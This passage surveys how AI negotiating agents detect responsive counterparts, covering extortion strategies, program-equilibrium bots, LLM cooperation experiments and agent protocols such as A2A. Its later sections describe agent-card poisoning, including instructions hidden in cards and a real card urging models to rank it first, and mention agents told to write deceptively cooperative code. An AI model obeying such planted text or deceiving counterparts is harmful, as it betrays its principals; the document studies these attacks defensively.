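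A probe would correctly find the extortioner responsive, because the extortioner's dependence, D, is 0.35 in a round when it cooperates and 0.27 in a round when it defects. An agent that checked only whether its cooperation brought more cooperation would therefore accept a poor bargain.

Extortion is worthwhile only against a player that adapts. A player that always defects will not change its behaviour, and against one that always cooperates, extortion earns 3.73 points a round while defecting every time earns 5. But a player that keeps adjusting its behaviour to improve its own score will learn to cooperate with an extortioner.

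Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this weakness can lead to cooperation when both players have it. They trained small neural networks from scratch on 100-round games. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against players with fixed, randomly drawn rules. These rules specified the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Most of the fixed-rule players therefore reacted to the previous round, and few were fixed scripts. The networks were not told which kind of player they faced.

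The learners ended up cooperating with each other. They ended up defecting when the researchers gave them the fixed player's probabilities or a flag that marked another learner, and also when they had trained only against another learner.

To explain this, the researchers reproduced the process in three steps. First, they trained a network only against the fixed players, and it learned to identify its opponent during a game and adjust its play. Then they froze that network and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they had two extortioners play each other while both kept learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training strengthened the change.

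It matters that both kept adapting, because two copies of the fixed extortioner in the table would end up in mutual defection. Each copy's score would have to exceed 1 by three times as much as the other's, which is possible only if both scores are exactly 1.

On this account, labels prevent cooperation because a network that knows its opponent in advance has no need to adapt during the game. Other learners then gain nothing by trying to shape its behaviour, so the pressure that led to cooperation never develops. This result concerns what training produces, and doesn't imply that an agent already in use would do better not to know who its counterpart is.

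A deployed language model may be more like the frozen network than the pair that kept learning. It adapts within a conversation, but its parameters stay the same until the developer releases a new version. Someone who could bargain with it thousands of times might find the most profitable way to extort it.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open language models each play 30-round games against two extortionate players and two generous ones. The generous players are willing to accept less than the other player to keep cooperation going. The researchers subtracted each model's rate of cooperation with the extortionate players from its rate with the generous ones.

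Among the models that reason at length before answering, the difference was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and only 0.02 for Olmo 3. Two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, averaged −0.03. Llama was more likely to cooperate after the opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

A one-sentence reminder raised Qwen's difference from 0.53 to 0.80. The reminder was that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The paper's summary table lists the 0.80 next to 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models, which makes the reminder look almost twice as effective as it was. The same reminder didn't help the chat model that also received it.

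A large difference isn't necessarily good for the model's score. Against extortioners, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, earning about 1 point a round. Cooperating with the extortioner in the table would have earned 1.91. Refusing to cooperate makes sense if the opponent might respond by offering better terms, but these programs never would. All four opponents respond to the model's moves, so Jung and colleagues' test shows whether a model reacts to the terms on offer, but not whether it would notice a fixed script.

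### How much the prompt decides

Huynh and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to identify the strategies that language models were using. They generated artificial games played by four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. With 5% of the moves changed at random, the best classifier, a network that processes the rounds in order, identified the right strategy about 94% of the time. An agent could run a similar classifier on its counterpart's moves alongside its own reasoning.

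When both sides cooperate throughout a game, always cooperate, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift produce the same moves, so no classifier can tell them apart. Huynh and colleagues gave such games every label that fitted. They report that always cooperate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common strategy, at 31.7%, but in some of those games the model could equally have been playing tit for tat against an opponent that never defected.

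Their experiments also suggest that models react to details with no strategic importance. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, yet GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected less. The findings on language are harder to use because the main text links Vietnamese prompts with more unconditional defection, while the appendix links them with the most unconditional cooperation.

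In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a prompt changes how a model plays. They told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and gave this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. When two copies of the model played each other for ten rounds, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. By comparison, the most and least cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's study were 70 points apart.

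The format also determined whether GPT-5.2 exploited the opponent that always cooperates. It earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table. With the table, it must therefore have defected from the first round, before it had seen any of the opponent's moves, so its higher score is not evidence that the table helped it recognise an opponent it could exploit.

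The effect of format depends heavily on the model. In the two-player games, changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek v3.2. Describing the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting, also tended to increase cooperation.

By contrast, the format of the model's memory made little difference. Ye and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 the history of the game as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and most changes in cooperation were below 10 points. The amount of history can still matter, whatever the format. The ten-round window that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used could drop the only rounds that distinguished tit for tat from always defect.

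An experiment with a single prompt can't establish how well a model recognises responsive counterparts in general. To find out how an agent will behave, a developer needs to test it with its actual instructions, then reword them and test it again.

### What matrix games leave out

A model playing a matrix game learns from the prompt that there is another player, what every outcome is worth, and which two moves are possible. An agent in a real exchange has to work out much of this itself. Tirapongprasert and colleagues even told the model in their prompt to think about what its opponent was likely to do. A shopping agent that sees a price fall gets no such hint, and it may never consider whether its own offer contributed to the change. It also has to decide what counts as cooperation. A seller who holds the price but adds free delivery has conceded something, and an agent that tracks only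 the price will miss it.

Matrix games also remove most timing problems, because both players move at once in numbered rounds and any reply to a move appears in later rounds. The fixed scripts in the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues either made the same move every time or chose by coin toss, so none followed a schedule like the hourly markdown on the bicycle.

Real counterparts can leave, so a probe that offends one may end the exchange instead of just losing the agent a few points. They can also talk. If a seller writes "this is my final offer", the agent has evidence that a list of past moves doesn't contain, but the seller may be lying.

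Affonso's results are a more direct reason not to apply conclusions from the prisoner's dilemma to haggling. The same models played bargaining games in which they divided a sum, and those that cooperated about 70% of the time in the dilemma did not demand smaller shares than the others. A buyer could therefore have learned little about how hard a seller's model would bargain from how readily it reciprocated in the dilemma.

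## Reading the other program, or knowing it is a copy

An agent needs several exchanges to learn from probes or bargaining patterns how a counterpart reacts. If it could read the counterpart's code, it might work this out before its first move.

Game theorists study this possibility with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each principal submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and both then choose a move. Each principal would do better by defecting if the programs couldn't read each other's code. Because they can, a program can make its cooperation depend on what the other would do, so submitting a program that always defects may lose the other side's cooperation. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by switching programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

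### From exact copies to proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) discusses five such programs. Two are fixed scripts that ignore the other program's code: CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. The third, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A principal who replaced one of them with any other program would get at most 1 point, because the remaining CliqueBot would defect.

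CliqueBot is brittle, however. It defects against a program that does exactly the same thing but contains an extra space.

FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev first described in unpublished work, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, because mathematicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

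It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, resolves this circularity. It says that if a set of axioms can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof from those axioms, then the axioms can also prove the statement itself. The axioms can therefore prove that having a proof makes a statement true only for statements they can prove anyway, even though proofs are supposed to establish truth.

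The two FairBots come to cooperate as follows:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each FairBot would then be able to prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the programs' code, so the axioms can prove "if there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
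5. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates.

The argument also works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 3 points when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. It checks whether the counterpart will cooperate, but not whether that cooperation depends on anything FairBot does.

### How PrudentBot recognises a script

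PrudentBot, the fifth program, cooperates only if it can prove that the counterpart will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot. These two proofs resemble the two halves of dependence, D, which compares the counterpart's response to cooperation with its response to defection.

When PrudentBot meets CooperateBot, it easily finds the first proof, that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, because CooperateBot's code always cooperates. CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot, so there is no proof that it would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 5 points.

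FairBot passes both tests, but the second requires an extra assumption. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if the axioms proved that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects, so the axioms could prove this only if they were inconsistent. Kurt Gödel showed that axioms like these can't prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot runs its second search with an added axiom that the original ones are consistent. It can then prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The first test is circular in the same way as before, and Löb's theorem again resolves it in favour of cooperation.

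The table shows how many points the program on the left gets against each counterpart.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs to check how its counterpart treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove this for a class of programs that decide by searching for proofs about the counterpart's behaviour. A program in this class that ignores how its counterpart treats third parties can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

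Still, PrudentBot tests the counterpart's code against only one defecting program, DefectBot. A program that cooperated with everything except DefectBot's exact code would pass, and PrudentBot would then cooperate with what is nearly a fixed script. Testing the counterpart against several different defecting programs would make this trick harder.

### The cost of proofs, and simulation as an alternative

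A real program can't search forever, so practical versions of FairBot stop after trying every proof up to a certain length. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding the required limit as an open problem and suggests starting with two simple programs and recording the lowest limit at which they cooperate.

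When a program's search for a proof fails, its default move can decide the game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) matches the limited FairBot, which defects unless it can prove that the counterpart cooperates, with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the counterpart defects. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. So both searches fail, FairBot defects, and its mirror image cooperates and gets nothing.

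Two FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate, so by the same symmetry, two of the trusting programs with that limit defect against each other.

A program can run the counterpart's code and copy the result instead of relying on proofs. Two programs that did this would simulate each other endlessly. To prevent this, each program can cooperate outright with a small probability, ε, and simulate the counterpart the rest of the time. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program further up copies it. If ε is 0.1, this takes ten runs on average.

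DefectBot gets 5 points when this program cooperates outright and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. Cooperating gets 3 points, which is at least as good if ε is no more than 1/2. The chance of another simulation must therefore be at least 1/2, just as the chance of another round had to be at least 1/2 for cooperating with grim trigger to do at least as well as defecting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites a proof that links such programs to repeated games more generally.

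The paper also explains why simulation becomes unmanageable with more players. In a three-player game, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, and the tenth layer alone contains about 357 simulations.

Principals may choose different methods, so it matters whether their programs can cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot cooperates with the simulating program, and that both cooperate with a program that looks for a weaker proof, that the counterpart will cooperate if the program itself does. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

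PrudentBot needs a small change to join the group. The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so nobody can prove that it will defect. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot accepts a proof that the counterpart's probability of defecting against DefectBot meets a chosen threshold. If ε is 0.05, the two programs cooperate as long as the threshold is no more than 95%.

### Language models as readers and writers of code

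FairBot can reason about programs that are a few lines long. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody knows how to prove from them how the model will respond to every possible offer. An agent that had the weights and the prompt could run the model on one message, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what a program does in that case. But the model might behave differently on the next message, and if it chooses its words partly at random, it might not even answer the same message the same way twice. The companies behind the leading models also keep their weights secret.

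A language model can get round this by writing a short program that plays on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can read such programs. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Asking Mistral Small to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 40% to 80%. Strategies that involve chance were harder to classify.

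A model with a perfect score on this test might still be unable to tell which of always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger would respond to a defection, because the correct answer is the same for all three.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds. The programs received each other's code as input, and between games the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the opponent's moves, not its code.

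The agents kept adapting to each other's strategies when they wrote their programs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The programs themselves did less of this adapting while playing. In a game of ten rounds, watching the opponent's moves is often enough. Reading its code would matter more in a single-round game, which this experiment didn't include.

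Some of the agents had instructions to deceive, including through how their code looked. Only these agents often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They didn't do much better than their opponents, though a more skilled deceiver might. An agent that judges a program by reading it, without proving anything about it, has to allow for code written to look more cooperative than it is.

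### Certifying what is running

Reading code helps only if the counterpart runs the code it shows. A seller could publish FairBot and run DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their moves without changing anything the other can observe, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, even when the players have access to information about each other's programs. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example, because a program can pass every test and behave differently on any input outside the tests.

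They also adapt FairBot for an agent that can narrow the counterpart down to several possible programs. This version adds up the probabilities of the programs that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Unlike the original, it can lose to a defector, because the counterpart may turn out to be one of the other programs.

Remote attestation lets an agent check that its counterpart is running the program it published. Some processors have a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program. If the hashes match and the chip is sound, the counterpart is running the published program. A match doesn't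 show whether the program reciprocates, so somebody still has to read or test it.

For a language-model agent, attestation could cover the weights, the prompt and the surrounding software. If all of these were public, a buyer's agent could run its own copy of the seller's agent and probe it as often as it liked, without offending the real seller or conceding any money. However, a seller whose prompt contains a floor price of $170 won't want to publish that prompt.

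A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, a seller could use one to prove that its program cuts the price after every raise until it reaches a floor, while keeping the floor secret. This only works if the program is simple enough to prove such things about. With a language model, the more realistic use is to prove that a particular answer came from a particular model.

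Work on these tools for agents is at an early stage. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put nearly £50 million into its Scaling Trust programme, which aims to let agents coordinate securely. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's first teams are building sandboxes that use trusted execution environments and studying "self-proving" models, which learn to produce checkable proofs along with their answers. ARIA also plans a competition in which the resulting tools and agents will face deliberate attacks.

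One of the funded teams, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), has a £2.4 million grant. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent that deals with suppliers it has never met. A steelmaker might use authenticated bank transactions and invoices to prove that it bought green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke. It could then support its claim to make low-carbon steel without disclosing its accounts.

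Such a proof concerns what the company has done, and a supplier that makes exactly the steel it claims may still never change its price in a negotiation. CCTI's aim of letting agents prove their reasoning to each other is closer to the question of responsiveness. The centre was only getting started in October 2026, and Kleppmann said it would later run experiments on whether cryptographic proofs help language-model agents reach agreement.

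### When the counterpart is a copy

An agent might be able to predict its counterpart without reading any code if the two are copies. Anatol Rapoport, who later entered tit for tat in Axelrod's tournaments, argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate even in a single round. Two identical players will make the same choice, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. They will get 3 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect, so both should cooperate.

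But a copy that makes the same choice as the agent isn't responding to it. If somebody overrode the agent's move at the last moment, the copy's move wouldn't change, so D is 0. The two moves match because they have a common cause, as they did when the buyer's agent and the bicycle listing followed the same clock. Here, though, the common cause includes the reasoning the agent uses to decide.

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing that its counterpart is a copy gives an agent a reason to cooperate. According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what its choice causes, and should therefore defect. According to evidential decision theory, it should also consider what its choice reveals about the copy, and should therefore cooperate. A developer who writes the rule that both copies follow can avoid the dispute, because changing the rule changes both moves.

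Exact copies are rare. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that to be exact copies, two agents would need the same model, with its weights numerically compressed in the same way, and the same surrounding software and instructions. The agents in Project Deal shared a model, but buyers' agents and sellers' agents had opposite aims. Even the format of a prompt can change how often a model cooperates, so two agents with the same model name may behave very differently.

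The name can still affect how a model plays. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round game for two players. Each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each of them. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half the games the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in the other half they falsely told it that it was playing itself. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions. The table shows how the false statement changed the average contribution, in points, when both players had the same instructions.

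| Model | Told to favour the common good | Told only the rules | Told to favour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The paper's table and conclusions show the selfish pairs contributing more, although one sentence in the paper reports the opposite. For every model except Llama, the gap was already 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the players had seen any moves. These models were therefore reacting to the name rather than to anything the counterpart had done.

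The effect also changed with the experimental setup. Long and Teplica ran the games again with reworded prompts that didn't ask for reasoning or repeat the opponent's name each round. The twelve differences corresponding to those in the table were then all 0.7 points or less. In a third study, each model actually played against three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4, told to favour the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew whom it was playing, whereas the same instruction had gone with smaller contributions in the first study. The name clearly affects how these models play, but a developer couldn't use it to predict whether they would cooperate more or less.

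Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their counterpart, from 0% to 100%, instead of giving its name. Each model played a one-round prisoner's dilemma ten times at each level. Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated seven times out of ten at 80% but never at 100%, and the older GPT-4o was inconsistent throughout.

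The switch makes sense if we treat the score as the probability, b, that the counterpart will make the same change of plan as the agent. Suppose that both intend to cooperate, for 3 points each, and the agent considers defecting. With the payoffs used so far, it would get 1 point if the counterpart also defects and 5 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4b. Cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this reasoning, and acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would reject it whatever the score.

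The calculation is sound only if the score measures how likely the two agents are to make the same choice in this game. Most of the models didn't check whether it did. Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score supposedly came from, such as a personality test, moral dilemmas or coin tosses, and the source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified similarity in coin tosses or die rolls as irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when that score was 100%.

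A well-founded similarity score shows that two agents gave similar answers to a particular set of questions under particular instructions. It doesn't show that they will choose alike when one is buying and the other selling, or that the counterpart will react to anything the agent does. A high score also doesn't mean that the counterpart is cooperative, since two copies of GPT-5.4 mini would be perfectly similar and would both defect.

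Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores and had the models play with them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models gave such different answers that they almost always defected, and they achieved only about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they rated themselves much more alike and achieved 62% of the gain. These higher scores exaggerated how often the models agreed, but they led to cooperation because both sides believed them. An agent that supplied a forged score and then defected would have done better still, while the counterpart that trusted the score would have done worse.

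## What agent protocols prove about the other party

Few counterparts will let an agent read their code, but some present credentials before the first offer. The most developed credentials come with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different companies delegate work to one another. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). A connector that the software company MuleSoft updated on 2 November still used version 1.0 (*A2A Connector Release Notes*).

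The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that agents work together without seeing each other's plans, memory or tools. The protocol therefore hides the internals that FairBot and PrudentBot needed to read.

### A first contact, step by step

Suppose the buyer's agent is dealing for the first time with an A2A agent run by the bicycle's seller. It first fetches the seller's agent card, which sits under a standard file name on the seller's domain. It connects over HTTPS, so the seller's server has to present a certificate for that domain, and certificate authorities issue one only to people who can show that they control the domain. The certificate therefore shows that the card came from whoever controls the domain, but not who that is. A fraudster who registers a domain name one letter away from a famous shop's can get a valid certificate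 for it.

Next, the agent reads the counterpart's card, which has fourteen fields. The eight required fields list its name, description, version number, skills, supported optional features, input formats, output formats, and the addresses where it takes requests. The optional fields include the organisation behind the counterpart and any signatures.

The card's contents are only assertions. The organisation's name is free text, so anybody can enter Google's. The specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept", and Ghumare points out that no standard defines what a skill means. The agent can easily check some entries. If the card advertises live updates, for example, the agent can request them and see whether they arrive. A claim to negotiate fairly is much harder to check. If the address for requests is on a different domain from the card, the agent also has to check a second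 certificate.

The seller may also have signed the card. The seller's software leaves out the signature field, puts the rest into a standard form with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and signs that text with a private key. The standard form ensures that copies of the same card match character for character. The buyer's agent rebuilds the text from the card it received, finds the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one word of the description.

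A valid signature proves that the card is exactly what the keyholder signed. How much the agent learns about the keyholder depends on where the public key came from. If the signature links to a key on the seller's own domain, the agent learns little that the certificate hadn't already established, and the fraudster with the lookalike domain can sign a card in the same way. A signature is more useful when the card arrived through a catalogue, or when the agent already had the key from a source it trusts.

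A signature protects a card's integrity, but the agent must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key, as Ghumare explains. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* therefore overstates what signing does when it promotes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to a framework for building agents, describes them as independent settings.

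So far, the buyer's agent has proved nothing about itself. If the card requires a login, the agent obtains credentials outside the protocol and sends them with every request. The server may then provide a longer card, which can differ between clients. Such a server responds to the agent's identity, as Amazon did when it turned Muse away, not to how the agent bargains.

The agent can now send its first message, an offer of $150. The server either answers directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "input required". The reply proves that software at that address received the message and can produce valid A2A responses. The status is another assertion, because the server can mark a task as completed without doing anything useful.

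Later messages can carry a second identifier that groups them into one conversation. The specification lets the server use this identifier to keep a memory of the conversation, but doesn't require it. A timed listing could accept the identifier, set the status to "input required" after every bid, and take its next price from the schedule. The server also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so an agent that wants to compare its bids with the seller's replies should keep its own record.

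### A2A, MCP and fixed scripts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a calendar or a price lookup. An MCP server usually runs ordinary code that takes the agent's inputs and returns a result. An agent reached through A2A is more likely to run on a language model, remember earlier messages and adapt to them.

MCP's July 2026 version sharpened this difference. According to the change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it removed sessions, which used to link a client's successive requests, and the list of tools no longer varies between connections. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. For a server that has to remember something between calls, the Model Context Protocol announcement recommends issuing a handle, an identifier that the agent's model passes back as an input.

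A handle is a visible sign that the server connects one call with another, but a server without one may still have memory. It may recognise the agent by its login and look up the agent's past behaviour in a database. An MCP tool can also use a language model to haggle.

A fixed script can also use A2A. Ghumare reproduces a sample agent whose card advertises an "Echo Bot" skill. The agent posts "Processing..." before its result and "Done!" after it, whatever the client wrote. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes another A2A agent that runs predefined scenarios to test whether software in different programming languages follows the protocol.

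An agent card doesn't guarantee that its owner uses A2A. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a search of 22,341 hosts, taken from a catalogue of services that programs can use, which found 65 providers with a card. Some of the cards led to MCP servers rather than A2A ones, including the card for an archive of live recordings by the band Phish.

A card reveals little about responsiveness. If 60% of responsive sellers and 40% of fixed scripts published one, for example, finding a card would multiply the odds of responsiveness by 1.5, about as much as one favourable round of the coin-toss test described earlier. Lane's search didn't measure the real percentages, because it fetched cards without bargaining with the agents behind them.

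### Manipulated cards

A language model usually reads the card before choosing a counterpart, so the card's text can influence the choice. Security researchers call exploiting this influence "card poisoning". Ghumare describes two forms that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address where requests are sent, or can hide instructions in the card's descriptions and examples.

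Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, divide such manipulation into ten kinds. They took 60 harmless cards from real websites, made one altered version of each card for every kind, and asked nine language models to judge them. The table gives the share of altered cards that the best and worst models caught.

| Kind of manipulation | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Nemo |
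|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Adds instructions for the agent that reads the card | 100% | 52% |
| Ranking manipulation | Adds unsupported claims of superiority over rivals | 100% | 23% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Asks the software that screens cards for a clean verdict | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together | 98% | 28% |
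| Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as cryptocurrency trading by a weather agent | 95% | 18% |
| URL pivot | Sends requests to an unexpected address | 93% | 53% |
| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or unusual characters | 100% | 43% |
| Context pollution | Buries instructions in long, irrelevant text | 92% | 58% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves information out or makes it contradictory | 97% | 27% |

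Overall, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered cards and Mistral Nemo 34%. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged only one of the 60 originals.

The models form one stage of a checker called SecCard, which first confirms that a card follows the A2A format, then applies fixed rules to check for signs such as invisible characters. The language model evaluates the card's meaning. It has no tools or memory, so an injected instruction can corrupt its verdict but can't make it do anything else.

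To find out what real cards contain, the researchers contacted 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Two people labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, and its description included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" when somebody asks for such tools. A language model may follow this as an instruction, though a person would see it as pushy advertising.

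On these real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, along with 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the benign cards, which would make it nearly useless as an automatic filter. False alarms matter more here than in the first test because only 9% of the real cards were untrustworthy, compared with 91% of the test cards.

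These tests measured whether models noticed manipulation, not whether the manipulation would have changed an agent's choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a benign card may misbehave once the conversation starts, as in session smuggling, which a later section covers.

A fixed script doesn't need a manipulated card. If the bicycle seller's card states that the agent sells second-hand bicycles and accepts offers, the card may be accurate even though the price falls on a timer, and SecCard would be right to pass it.

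### Requests, payments, names and delegation

Web Bot Auth is a method for identifying programs that visit websites. An operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and its program signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the name of the website and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year.

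Such a signature can prove that a request came from OpenAI's system, but it doesn't identify the user whose instructions the agent follows. It also wouldn't help the buyer in the bicycle sale, because the seller would learn who runs the buyer's agent while the buyer would learn nothing about the seller.

Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, prove what a buyer has authorised. An intent mandate sets the conditions under which an agent may buy while its user is away, such as the type of item and a price limit. A cart mandate records the user's approval of a particular purchase at a particular price. A payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent took part. If a dispute follows, the signatures help establish who agreed to what. A year later, payment authorisation still ran alongside A2A rather than inside it, according to Ghumare.

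A signed limit of $200 proves that the buyer's agent isn't authorized to pay $250. It doesn't show whether the agent will raise its $155 bid if the seller lowers the price. Revealing the limit could also hurt the buyer, because a seller that knew it would have little reason to accept less than $200.

The Agent Name Service (ANS), now a Linux Foundation project, applies the internet's domain name system to agents. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* groups the second version of ANS with other schemes that prove control of a domain or network address. Sine (2026) claims in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that a business can also use ANS to verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether the owner or software has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed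 to the standard.

Sine gives the example of an agent that helps companies choose suppliers. A supplier could buy the agent, keep its name and software, and nudge it to recommend the supplier's own products. News of such a sale is useful to an agent that has already tested the counterpart, because the test results may no longer hold. But a new prompt can change an agent's behavior just as much as a new owner can, and ANS would reveal a new prompt only if the prompt counted as part of the registered software.

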